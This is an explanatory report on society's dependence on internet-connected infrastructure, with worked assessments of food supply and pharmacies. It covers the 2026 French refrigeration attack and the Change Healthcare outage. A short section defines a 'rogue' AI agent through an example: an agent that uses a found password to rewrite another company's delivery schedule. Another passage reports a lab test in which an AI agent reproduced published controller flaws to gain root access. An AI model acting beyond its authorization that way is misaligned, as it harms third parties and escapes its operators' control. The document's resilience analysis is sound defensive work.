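# Society's dependence on internet-connected infrastructure and how failures would spread if autonomous software disrupted it

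## Basic concepts and the steps of an assessment

Connected infrastructure means the essential services that need data networks to operate: food warehouses and shops, pharmacies, railways and airlines, banks, and electricity and water companies. Most of them use the public internet for some tasks and private networks for others. Many count as "critical infrastructure". *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security in these services, defines the term as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services.

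Concern about how such failures combine predates the current wave of AI. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, cited the 1998 failure of Galaxy 4, a telecommunications satellite, and California's prolonged power crisis as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure affects others directly and indirectly. Since then, seemingly separate organizations have come to rent the same computing services and install the same software. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared software, common AI models and synchronized automation can let failures spread along routes that a map of pipes and power lines would not show.

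### Between a shop till and the computer it consults

A cashier scans a tin of soup, and the till fetches the price from a computer in a data centre, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away. In *Beyond infrastructure*, a paper on the resilience of the internet, Howell (2025) divides the connection between them into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of physical links such as cables, satellites, towers and the exchange points where networks meet. The logical layer identifies the connected devices and sets the protocols by which they communicate. The application layer sits on top and holds the programs people use.

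The physical connection runs by cable or Wi-Fi to a router in the building, then over fibre or through a mobile mast to an internet provider, and then over long-distance fibre. Every device along the way needs electricity.

The till's software usually stores the distant computer's name, not its numerical address. The domain name system (DNS), a worldwide directory spread over many servers, supplies the address. When DNS fails, the till cannot look up where to send its request, even if the distant computer and all the cables are working.

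Once a request has an address, it needs a path. NIST's *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards institute, explains that the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and that the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) computes paths between them. *RFC 4271* (Li and Hares), the technical standard for BGP, describes it as a means for networks to exchange "reachability" information. Each network announces which addresses traffic can reach through it and which other networks lie on the way, and routers use those announcements to choose a route. Howell credits BGP with keeping data moving when a link breaks, but also lists it among the functions whose failure can cascade through the internet. BGP can steer traffic around a cut cable if another path exists, but a wrong announcement corrupts the information routers need to find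 a working path.

The firm that supplied the till often stores the shop's prices on computers it rents in a cloud data centre, which also serves many unrelated customers. Before the price system sends a price, it checks that the till and the cashier are authorised, and this check may depend on a separate login service run by another company. If the login service is unavailable, the price system rejects every request, even when it is otherwise working.

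Software updates are an unusual dependency because a shop's till can run for weeks without one. The update channel is dangerous because whoever sends updates can change the program on every till at once. A bad update can therefore stop a shop that would have kept running if no update had arrived.

Dependence on accurate clocks is easy to overlook. Encrypted connections rely on certificates with start and expiry dates, so a till whose clock is badly wrong may reject a genuine server. Telecommunications networks need much more precise timing, and Howell notes that they depend heavily on time signals from GPS satellites, often through receivers that use a single frequency.

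Private networks use the same kinds of router, cable and protocol as the public internet but restrict who may join. A bank may link its branches this way, and a power company its substations. Many private networks still share wires with the public internet, because they run on leased capacity on a fibre that also carries public traffic or through an encrypted tunnel across the public internet. A service can fail while the public internet works normally, because its own login server or internal router has broken. A private network with separate links can also keep working through a public outage, so whether news websites load is a poor guide to whether a hospital or a depot can work.

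### Dependencies, and how failures travel along them

A dependency is a service's need for something another service supplies, such as a shop till's need for electricity. An interdependency is a need that runs both ways. For example, a mobile mast needs power from the grid, and the grid company's repair crews need the mobile network to find faults. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, a framework from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Lewis and Petit treat an interdependency as two one-way dependencies and advise analysts to examine each direction.

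Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted these links into four classes. Lewis and Petit describe this scheme as still the most widely used in the homeland security field. Penn State World Campus reprints the original definitions and examples for a course on health care systems.

- A physical link carries goods or energy. A railway brings coal to a power station, and each supplies something the other requires.
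- A cyber link carries information, such as the data that a computerized system needs to manage the flow of railcars.
- A geographic link is mere closeness. A power line and a fibre cable hang under the same bridge, and damage to the bridge can cut both.
- A logical link is any other mechanism, typically a human decision. Petrol gets cheap, holidaymakers take to the roads, and traffic jams follow.

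The last class is the hardest to put on a diagram. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts have used it as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely build it into their assessments. It still matters in a network outage. If people hear that card payments have stopped, they queue for cash, and working cash machines run empty.

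A cascading failure is a failure in one service that causes another to fail, which may cause further failures. For example, a substation trips, the water company's pumps stop, and taps run dry. In Lewis and Petit's terms, a household here has a first-order dependency on water and a second-order dependency on the electricity that pumps it, separate from the electricity the household uses itself. Power engineers use the word "cascading" more narrowly, so an engineer and an emergency planner can disagree about whether a cascade took place even though both are using the word correctly. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, uses it for the uncontrolled successive loss of elements within the electricity system, according to *Cascading Failure*, an entry in CIPedia, a glossary of infrastructure protection.

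In a common-cause failure, several services fail together because they share a component or weakness. For example, if two grocers rent tills from the same supplier and the supplier's server crashes, both stop selling, even though neither depends on the other.

Damage to a bridge that carries both a power line and a fibre cable can also be a common-cause failure. Rinaldi and his co-authors acknowledge that the line and the cable do not influence each other's state, and CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* lists "geographical dependency" as an incorrect term that people often use for common-cause failure. The glossary's position is more logical, but the geographic class is still useful in an assessment because it prompts someone to check what the bridge carries.

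Rinaldi's scheme has a further type, the escalating failure, in which one failure makes a separate failure worse or slower to repair. In *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008) give the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as an example. A separate failure in monitoring software prevented a power-line incident from being contained before it spread across the grid.

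### Why failures at the same moment do not prove a cascade

When a dozen services fail within an hour, they may share a weakness, or one failure may have spread to the others through dependencies, which is called a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic failure paths, distinguish between the two and warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. Laprie and colleagues note that the two can also combine, since a common cause can start a cascade.

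Howell supplies the arithmetic for joint outages. Let P_A and P_B be the chances that network A and network B are down at a given time, and ρ the correlation between their outages. The chance that both are down is

P_A × P_B + ρ × √[P_A(1 − P_A) × P_B(1 − P_B)]

If two networks are each down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises about thirtyfold to 0.31%, though neither network has become less reliable. A shop that buys a second connection and estimates its risk by multiplying the two outage rates will therefore badly overestimate its protection. Howell adds that individual operators have little reason to care about this correlation, since a joint outage hurts a firm's reputation no more than an outage of its own, and possibly less.

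The formula does not show why ρ is above zero. A shared cable would raise ρ, and so would B's dependence on A. To distinguish dependence from a shared cause, analysts need evidence that B needed something A supplied, lost it, and failed as a result. Timing helps when analysts know how long B can run without that supply. If a telephone exchange has four hours of battery power but fails two minutes after a power cut, either the batteries were faulty or the power cut did not cause the failure.

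The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Larger buffers slow a cascade, but they do little for two grocers whose tills run the same defective program. Those grocers need to use different programs from each other or have a way to sell without one.

### Autonomous software

Autonomous software acts on other systems without a person approving each action. The term is unrelated to the "autonomous system" of internet routing, which ICANNWiki's *Autonomous System* describes as a set of routers under a single technical administration. BGP joins many of these separate networks together.

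One of three cases that matter for disruption is malfunctioning automation, which does the job its operator gave it, but wrongly. For example, a reordering program misreads an empty shelf as full and cancels the delivery. Laprie and colleagues, who model the computers that control a power grid, divide undetected faults into passive ones, which prevent operators from seeing trouble on the grid, and active ones, which trigger unnecessary changes to it. Active faults are more worrying here because the software keeps acting.

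A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, and it does not need AI to do so. How far it spreads depends on how many machines have the weakness it exploits and how many of those it can contact. A single laptop that connects to both a public and a private network may be enough to carry it from one to the other.

In an AI agent, an AI model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent is rogue when it acts outside what its operator authorized, regardless of motive. For example, an agent instructed to keep one shop's shelves full is rogue if it finds a password and rewrites another company's delivery schedule, even if the result is useful. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dangerous behaviour does not require malevolence.

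The cases overlap. A rogue agent could release a worm, and an agent that makes a mistake within its permissions is malfunctioning automation. It can also be unclear whether software counts as autonomous. Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant in a grid control room that draws on a document an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching action, which a tired operator accepts. Because a person approved the action, the software was formally not autonomous. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer can see good evidence, has enough time to weigh it, and has both the authority and the practical means to stop or change what happens. An assessment should treat software as autonomous when human approval does not meet this standard.

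### The assessment, in order

Published methods start with description and move to calculation later. *Preliminary interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues, 2017) begins with a qualitative phase, and the first step in Lewis and Petit's framework is to establish what users of the analysis need from it. This section follows the same order.

1. Name the service and the minimum people need from it. A minimum is something like "infant formula on sale every day", not "normal trading".
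2. Trace its inputs, then the inputs of those inputs. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* looks upstream to suppliers, inside the organization, and downstream to whoever relies on it.
3. Record a buffer and a fallback for each input. The buffer is the time the service can continue after losing the input, thanks to stock, spare capacity or batteries. The fallback is a slower way of working without the usual system, such as paper records or cash.
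4. Find the shared components, including any that a fallback relies on.
5. Describe the disruption: what fails, what the software goes on doing, and for how long.
6. Calculate how far it spreads and when each buffer runs out.
7. Estimate the harm to people, by duration.
8. Plan containment and recovery: what to disconnect, how to work offline, and in what order to restore.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on a single sheet with five columns. The entries below are for an imaginary village shop. The minimum is that residents can buy bread, milk, tinned food and infant formula every day.

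| Input | Supplier | Buffer | Fallback | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Local substation | None for the till; a day for closed freezers | Torches and tinned goods | The whole village and the mobile mast |
| Prices and stock records | Till firm's cloud system | Until closing time, from a saved copy | Printed price list, handwritten tally | Every shop with the same till |
| Card payments | Payment company, over broadband | None | Cash; a credit notebook for known customers | Most shops in the region |
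| Broadband | Fibre along the main road | None | Mobile hotspot | The mobile mast, which uses the same fibre |
| Deliveries | Wholesaler, through an online order | Three days of stock | Order by mobile phone | Every shop the depot supplies |

The last column shows why many of the backups in the column before it may not work. The hotspot can fail along with the main connection because the mast sends its traffic through the same fibre. The telephone order has the same flaw. Lewis and Petit make a wider point that generators, stored fuel and priority for refuelling are not enough preparation for power cuts, because resilience also depends on things outside one organization's control.

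Suppose a faulty program at the network company shuts down the fibre on Monday morning and shuts it down again after each restart. Card payments, live prices and the hotspot all fail at once from this common cause. The shop keeps selling for cash, using its saved prices and then the printed list. If handwritten sales take twice as long and the shop is normally busy all day, it loses half its output, which is an inoperability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Residents with cash, or with their names in the notebook, can still buy the minimum. The failure cascades to the shop's stock on Thursday, when the shelves are bare because no order reached the wholesaler.

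A cheap remedy is a standing agreement that the wholesaler sends last week's quantities if it hears nothing by noon. The agreement is a logical link in Rinaldi's sense, and it works only if the depot can still pick and dispatch goods. To recover, the staff enter the handwritten sales before they turn automatic reordering back on. Otherwise the program calculates from Monday's stock figures and orders too little.

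## Tracing how food supply depends on the network

The village shop ran out of bread because one order never reached the wholesaler. A supermarket chain sends thousands of such orders every night, and several programs have to run in sequence before the food from any of them reaches a shelf. Yoghurt is a useful example to follow because it keeps for a few weeks at most, and only if it stays cold the whole way.

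### From the dairy to the till

Software at the chain's head office predicts how many pots each shop will sell each day, using past sales from the tills adjusted for weather, holidays and promotions. Ordering software subtracts what the shop already has and orders the difference from a regional depot. The depot's software adds up the shops' orders and sends the total to the dairy. The dairy cannot wait long for the order, because cows give milk every day and raw milk keeps for only a few days.

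At the depot, a warehouse management system records where each pallet is and directs workers to it through a headset or a handheld scanner. Some depots use automated cranes instead. Dispatch software groups the goods into lorry loads and sets the order of the stops. Refrigeration controllers keep the yoghurt cold in the dairy, the depot, the lorry and the shop. The till looks up the price and takes the payment, usually over a card network that has its own dependencies. It also records the sale, and that record is used in the next forecast.

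The times below are planning estimates for an ordinary supermarket chain, not measurements. A chain can measure its own times only by switching the software off for a shift and trying to operate without it.

| Step | What staff can do by hand | How long that works |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Repeat last week's sales for the same weekday | One or two weeks; less near a holiday or in a heatwave |
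| Automatic ordering | Count a few hundred fast-selling products and phone the order through | Several days, with growing gaps and surpluses |
| Warehouse control | Pick from a printed list of locations, slowly; almost nothing in a crane-operated depot | A day or two, until the list is out of date |
| Truck dispatch | Reuse the last plan and give drivers printed routes | About a week |
| Refrigeration control | Run each unit from its own panel and read thermometers | For as long as staff can keep watch; if cooling stops, hours for open cabinets and about a day for closed freezers |
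| Tills | Sell from saved prices, or write sales down and take cash | Days with saved prices; hours with pen and paper in a busy shop |

The fallbacks also rely on some of the same staff. The person who would count stock on the shelves is often the one who would write receipts, so if a chain loses ordering and tills together, neither fallback will last for the full time listed in its row.

### The attack on French refrigeration

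Refrigeration needs the network less than any other step, because a cabinet can usually hold its temperature without an internet connection. Chains connect their cabinets to save money, as the security firm Claroty explains in *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, a study of a controller made by the Danish company Danfoss. Engineers can fix faults without travelling to every shop, and they can change temperature thresholds, operating schedules and alarm settings from a single web page. As with a till's update channel, anyone who gains control of the connection can shut down the shop.

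On the night of 11–12 October 2026, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from the French government's computer emergency team, outlines the method. A controller periodically stops cooling and briefly warms the coils to remove ice, and the intruders changed the settings for this defrost cycle to high temperatures. A closed freezer that loses power warms slowly because its contents are frozen, which usually gives a buffer of about a day. These units were heating their contents, so the buffer shrank to a few hours.

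Charles Dezon, who owns an Intermarché supermarket near Bordeaux, told *Le Monde* that the attack probably began around 23:00. Nobody noticed until 04:00, when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded by a sprinkler that had gone off after the cold room reached 50°C. Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*, which relays his account, adds that the intruders had lengthened the defrost cycle from one hour to eight, delaying the alarms. According to Food & Drink Business, Claroty had already found flaws that would let an intruder tamper with the cooling while the system still showed normal temperatures. A separate thermometer with its own battery and siren would have been a cheap defence at Dezon's shop.

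Intermarché and its sister brand Netto had the largest number of affected shops. *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, lists at least 300 shops for the two brands, over 100 for Coopérative U and "several" for E. Leclerc. The Intermarché figure is uncertain, because *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses* (2026) reports that the brand's owner, Les Mousquetaires, counted about 150 stores, where fridges stood at 50°C for six hours. Carrefour reported that 80 supermarkets were affected out of its 6,000 stores, and Antena 3 gives about 30 for Monoprix. CERT-FR also names Casino, the wholesaler Metro, several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. At least 15 sites had fires.

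The cost is less clear than the number of sites. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that Les Mousquetaires expected to lose several million euros. One Intermarché owner in Alsace, whose cold rooms reached 36°C, put her loss at €50,000. HuffPost Greece's *Συναγερμός στη Γαλλία* reports her figure and Intermarché's complaint that insurance does not cover such damage. If all 700 sites lost as much as the Alsace shop, the total would be €35 million, which agrees with press reports of "tens of millions". But one shop is a weak basis for a national estimate, and the sites ranged from butchers to wholesalers.

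The effect on shoppers was narrow. A photograph in the Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) shows empty refrigerators at an Intermarché in Brittany, but tins, bread and pasta were unaffected, and the affected shops were a small share of French supermarkets. If a cabinet's machinery is intact, a technician can get it cooling again by restoring its settings. Repairs take much longer when the machinery is damaged. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an Israeli food producer whose engineers needed most of a week to rebuild a refrigeration system after an intruder wrecked its compressors.

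### What the shops had in common

No cabinet in one shop depended on a cabinet in another, so this was a common-cause failure and not a cascade. Danfoss told AFP that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates, and that it had long advised supermarkets to replace it. Two days after the attack, *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reported that at least two of the shops used controllers from another maker, Dixell.

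The weakness they shared was therefore broader than one company's software. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, blamed fridges that owners had exposed directly to the internet with weak passwords, according to The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026). Such systems normally sit on a closed network, but Claroty's study, published two months before the attack, counted 2,765 Danfoss controllers reachable online. Strubel's explanation does not settle how the intruders got into each shop. Les Mousquetaires said the intruders had hit a service provider that manages its refrigeration, and Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* says the precise method is not public.

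The same approach worked again three weeks later, on 1–2 November, when refrigeration failed in shops in Belgium, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries. Published counts range from seven countries to at least twelve. Retailers in Britain largely escaped because Danfoss is a less popular brand there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. A country where most grocers buy from one maker would lack that protection. Copeland, which owns Dixell, says about two-thirds of North American grocery stores use its products (Jacobs, *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*), although not all of those products were vulnerable.

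Disconnecting the controllers from the open internet is quicker than replacing them, and French owners did so. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France fell by 71% after the attack. Even newer equipment still needs to be disconnected. On 24 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of another severe flaw in Danfoss controllers, for which the company had not yet released a fix.

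### Who was responsible, and how much skill it took

In a CERT-FR report that sets out the findings of a crisis centre combining France's cyber and intelligence agencies, the French government blames Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The most persuasive evidence is that the intruders' servers were also probing Schneider Electric industrial equipment during the same period, using techniques the unit had used since at least April. The other evidence is weaker on its own. The intruders used FOFA, a search tool for connected devices that is open to anyone. They left traces of Farsi, which an impostor could plant. A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicized the attack on 13 October, when it was already international news.

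French prosecutors have officially attributed the attack to Iran, but no trial has tested that attribution. They opened a judicial investigation in Paris on 9 November and requested international arrest warrants (Boero, 2026, *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C*). The chief prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, described the attack as "carried out to serve a foreign power, in this case, Iran" (quoted in Feldman, 2026, *Why Fridge Hacks In France Won't Trigger War Exclusion*). A week later, France asked its European partners to adopt sanctions within a month (Il Giornale, *La cyberunità iraniana dietro gli attacchi alle infrastrutture europee*). Iran denies any role. Responsibility for the November attacks is even less certain. Infosecurity Magazine also links them to Iranian state actors, but The Irish Times reported on 25 November that nobody had yet blamed a group for them.

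Even if a state sponsored the attack, it need not have been difficult. Ken Munro of the British security firm Pen Test Partners thought that moderately experienced hackers, including teenagers, could have carried it out. Arab48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026), which relays his view, also reported on 19 October that no evidence had emerged that the attack involved AI.

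Claroty then tested how quickly an AI agent could reproduce the flaws the firm had earlier found in Danfoss controllers (Zaltzman, 2026, *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*). The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. It gained full control of a laboratory device in 28 minutes for about $6, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars*.

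Those figures cover reproducing published flaws with an expert's help, not finding new ones or breaking into a shop unaided. The agent had references to the known flaws and a copy of the controller's software, which anyone can download. It still followed a wrong approach, and the researchers had to redirect it and give it a better tool. Danfoss had already fixed these flaws, so the danger falls on owners who have not installed the fix. If an attacker can turn a published description into a working intrusion in an afternoon, those owners have much less time to install it than a yearly maintenance visit allows.

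### When ordering or tills fail instead

The French attack destroyed stock, but the supply chain could still replace it. When ordering fails, food stays intact in the depot but does not reach stores. Ordering failures have emptied shelves for longer than the attack did, and the size of a company's loss is a poor indicator of how badly its customers were affected.

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is the main wholesaler to the American chain Whole Foods Market. In June 2025 it found intruders in its network and took systems offline. It then could not fill many orders, and gaps appeared on shelves at Whole Foods and independent shops. In filings with the US securities regulator, UNFI estimated that the disruption reduced sales by $350–400 million and net income by $50–60 million. UNFI normally sells about $87 million of goods a day, so it lost four to five days' trade. Over roughly three weeks of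 disruption, this gives an average inoperability of about 0.2. Individual shops could have fared far worse than the average, since one missed delivery can leave a shop with no milk.

Marks and Spencer was one of two British retailers that suffered intrusions in April 2025. It kept its food halls open but told investors that working manually had reduced food availability and increased waste. It expected to lose about £300 million of operating profit before insurance and other savings. Much of the disruption was to clothing, which it stopped selling online for about six weeks. Food customers found some gaps on the shelves, but the damage was mostly financial.

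The Co-op shut down some of its own systems to contain the intruders, and many of its shelves emptied. It later reported that it had lost £206 million in revenue and £80 million in profit for the half-year. Marks and Spencer expected to lose much more, but the harm to some Co-op customers was probably greater. The Co-op runs the only sizeable grocery shop in some villages and on some islands, and it had to give those shops priority for the stock it could move.

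Sweden's Coop, a separate company, had the opposite problem in July 2021. Criminals spread ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, through remote-management software from the American firm Kaseya. A supplier of Coop's tills used that software. The tills stopped working, and Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops with food still on the shelves. Some reopened early by having customers scan and pay with a mobile app, which worked because it did not rely on the tills.

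A Dutch case from October 2026 was milder. On the same day as the French attack, Ahold Delhaize, which owns the Albert Heijn supermarkets, took systems offline after a security problem. Albert Heijn stopped home deliveries but kept its shops open. Online orders make up about 10% of its sales, according to Newsbeast's *Χάκερς έκαναν τα ψυγεία σουπερμάρκετ να «βράζουν» στους 50°C*, so most customers could still buy food as usual. Dutch authorities found no sign of a link between the two incidents, as iefimerida's *Γαλλία* reports.

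### How long the shelves last

A shop whose deliveries shrink does not run out at once. Each day it sells some of its stock and receives a smaller amount back, so the shelf falls by the difference:

Days until empty = stock in days ÷ (demand − deliveries)

Demand and deliveries are multiples of normal daily sales, and stock is the number of days of normal sales it would cover. If a shop holds three days' stock and its deliveries fall to 0.4 of normal, the stock lasts 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 days at normal demand. If worried customers buy 50% more than normal, it lasts 3 ÷ (1.5 − 0.4) ≈ 2.7 days. These inputs and the others in the table are illustrative.

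| Deliveries, as a share of normal | Days at normal demand | Days at 1.5 times normal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 4.3 |

Extra buying shortens the time before shelves empty most when the supply problem is mild. With deliveries at 0.8, a shop's stock lasts about two weeks while it waits for a repair, but a rush of customers cuts that to little more than four days. Limiting purchases per customer can therefore delay empty shelves for longer than a modest improvement in deliveries would. The formula applies only while demand exceeds deliveries, because otherwise the shelf does not empty.

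Measured stocks are higher than three days' sales on average. The US Census Bureau's monthly retail survey puts inventories at food and drink shops at roughly three-quarters of a month's sales. But that figure combines wine and tinned beans with fresh milk, and it includes goods in retailers' warehouses, which may be out of reach when the warehouse software is down. An assessment therefore needs the chain's own figures for how much of each product is in its shops. The French attack also shows that a disruption can make existing stock unusable. The affected shops lost all their usable chilled stock overnight, and new deliveries didn't help until the cabinets were cold again.

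Food stocks usually last longer when customers have a choice of shops. Suppose a town has two equal supermarkets, each holding three days' stock, and one of them receives only 40% of its usual deliveries. Measured in one shop's normal daily sales, the two shops together start with 6 units of stock, sell 2 a day and receive 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 a day. The town's stock lasts 6 ÷ (2 − 1.4) = 10 days, twice as long as the damaged shop would last alone, provided that about 30% of the damaged shop's custom moves to its rival. People do switch. The Dutch news agency ANP reported that rival retailers received more delivery orders while Albert Heijn's service was down.

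Switching helps only if the rival has a different weak point. If both supermarkets buy from the same failed wholesaler, their combined deliveries fall to 0.8, and the town runs out in 6 ÷ (2 − 0.8) = 5 days, no later than the single shop would.

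## Tracing how pharmacies depend on the network

When a product is unavailable, patients have fewer alternatives than food shoppers. They usually cannot swap one medicine for another without a doctor's agreement, and a nearby pharmacy often relies on the same prescription service, insurers and wholesaler. But several of the computer steps between doctor and patient have little to do with whether the medicine is safe to take today, so staff can postpone some of them if they know which.

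### From the surgery to the counter

In Germany, a doctor's software sends a prescription to a server, and the pharmacy retrieves it when the patient presents a health card, a phone app or a printed code. One of these methods can fail while the others still work. *CompuGroup-Aktie gibt nach* reports that a fault at the technology company CompuGroup Medical stopped pharmacies across the country from reading health cards for several hours, but the app and printouts still worked. Printouts also worked when a service connecting pharmacies to the prescription network broke down, according to *E-Rezept* on PTA in Love, a trade site for pharmacy assistants. But the printed code points to a record on the server, so it would not help if the server failed.

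American doctors often send prescriptions through private companies. In March 2026 one of these, DrFirst, stopped receiving confirmations from a supplier for a small percentage of its prescriptions and used fax as a fallback. Pingoru's *DrFirst incident* (2026), a copy of DrFirst's status page, shows that the fault lasted seven and a half days.

The pharmacist next checks the antibiotic against the patient's other medicines. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of warfarin, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. The software warns of this only if the patient's record lists warfarin. Without the record, the pharmacist has to ask the patient, who may not remember, or contact the doctor. Contacting the doctor was harder in November 2026, when a Microsoft outage cut British pharmacies off from NHS email (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacies around the country affected by Microsoft outage*).

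To settle payment, an American pharmacy sends the insurer a claim while the patient waits, and the insurer replies within seconds with the patient's share of the price. German pharmacies bill insurers afterwards. *Digitale Apotheke* (2026), a fact sheet from ABDA, the federation of German pharmacists' associations, mentions that they also use software to apply insurers' discount contracts. Poland has moved part of this work to the doctor's office. Since 13 September 2026, its e-health system has caught some errors on subsidized prescriptions, such as too many packs, as the doctor writes them (Michalik, 2026, *To już koniec z takimi receptami. Wchodzi wielka zmiana. Wśród pacjentów zawrzało*). Patients should make fewer trips back to the doctor, but writing a prescription now depends on one more piece of software.

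The pharmacy's stock program also orders a replacement pack from a wholesaler. Few companies do this work, so many pharmacies depend on each one. McKesson delivers about a third of all prescriptions in North America, according to *Pharmaceutical giant McKesson warns of 'service degradation' following cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). When intruders stole data from McKesson in August 2026, the company warned of intermittent slowdowns but chose not to disconnect its systems, and customers could still order. A pharmacy that loses its wholesaler can still serve patients from its shelves. Its stock of common tablets may last for days, but it has no spare stock of an expensive cancer drug that it orders for one patient.

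Finally, in Europe, staff scan the pack to check that it is genuine, and hand it over.

### Which steps staff can skip

The table sorts the steps by what would go wrong without them. National laws differ, so an assessor should confirm the second column with the local regulator before an emergency.

| Step | Does the law require it? | Does the patient's safety depend on it? | What staff can do instead |
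|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | Yes, for prescription-only medicines | Yes | Accept paper, fax or a phone call, or use emergency-supply rules |
| Record and interaction check | Usually, as a professional duty | Yes | Question the patient, look at their pill boxes, consult a reference book |
| Insurance claim | Only to get the money | Mostly no | Dispense now and bill later |
| Wholesaler's order | No | Only if the shelf is empty | Phone the order through |
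| Authenticity scan | Yes, in the EU | Rarely on any one day | Write down the pack's code and scan later |

Staff can change how they do the first two steps but should not skip them. A handwritten order is as good for the patient as an electronic one, but nobody should give clarithromycin to an unfamiliar patient without asking what other medicines the patient takes.

Dispensing without a claim creates two problems, although the claim looks like the easiest step to skip. First, someone must bear the risk that the insurer later refuses to pay, and a small pharmacy cannot take that risk on a drug that costs thousands of dollars. Second, American insurers send safety warnings in their replies to claims, because they know what the patient has collected from other pharmacies. Without those warnings, pharmacy staff need to ask more questions than usual.

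### When a claims company failed

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and replies between pharmacies, doctors and insurers. The American Hospital Association says the company handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records. The second figure is a share of patient records, not pharmacy claims, so it gives only a rough idea of how many pharmacies relied on the company.

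Criminals locked Change Healthcare's computers with ransomware on 21 February 2024, and the company disconnected its systems to contain the damage. Cohen (2024) reported in *Cyberattack slows prescription processing at military pharmacies* that US military clinics around the world switched to filling prescriptions by hand and put urgent ones first. Kadena Air Base in Japan warned of longer waits, while McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas could not process new prescriptions and handed out only those it had already prepared. McConnell told other patients to have their doctors send the order to a civilian pharmacy, but the attack had disrupted some of those pharmacies too.

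Patients pay nothing for medicines at military clinics, so the disruption there suggests that the clinics relied on Change Healthcare for more than billing. An assessor who listed the company only as a payment supplier would have missed part of that reliance.

UnitedHealth announced on 7 March that electronic prescribing and pharmacy claims were working again, about two weeks after the attack. Other services took months to restore. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, the American Hospital Association found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported an effect on patient care, including delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. The association was asking the government for financial help at the time, which gave its members a reason to report harm. The survey also didn't measure unfilled prescriptions, the most important outcome for a pharmacy, because hospitals'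 answers don't cover patients who went home without their medicine after hearing the full price at the counter.

### Two ways to trace a package

Package tracing exists to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines away from patients. Europe and the United States both put a unique code on each pack but use it at different moments, so their pharmacies have different weak points.

The EU's system for verifying prescription medicines has applied since 9 February 2019 under the Falsified Medicines Directive, according to *securPharm and FMD verification* (2026). Each pack has a seal that shows tampering and a square barcode containing its own serial number, which the manufacturer uploads to a database. When the pharmacy hands over the pack, staff scan it and the database marks the number as used. If a counterfeiter copies the code onto a second box, the second scan triggers an alarm, as ABDA's *securPharm*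 (2026) describes for the German branch of the system. The check can therefore catch a fake before the patient receives it, but the pharmacy needs a working connection at every sale. ABDA's guideline for pharmacists, *securPharm Vorgehen in der Apotheke*, warns that every server and database in the chain has to be running.

In the US, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies to exchange electronic data about the packages they trade, according to *A Refill on Relief*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The data passes from owner to owner with the medicine, and pharmacists do not have to query a national database before each sale. If the exchange fails, deliveries are affected first, because a pharmacy may not accept stock without the seller's transaction data. Pharmacies could still sell medicines already on their shelves,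 a buffer that the European check does not provide.

The full American requirements took effect on 27 November 2023, but many companies were not ready and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave them more time. On 6 August 2026 it extended the exemption for small pharmacies to 27 November 2027. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy qualifies if the company that owns it had 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians on 27 November 2026. Qualifying pharmacies do not have to apply, and their trading partners may also use older methods when dealing with them. Larger pharmacies must comply or ask for an individual waiver.

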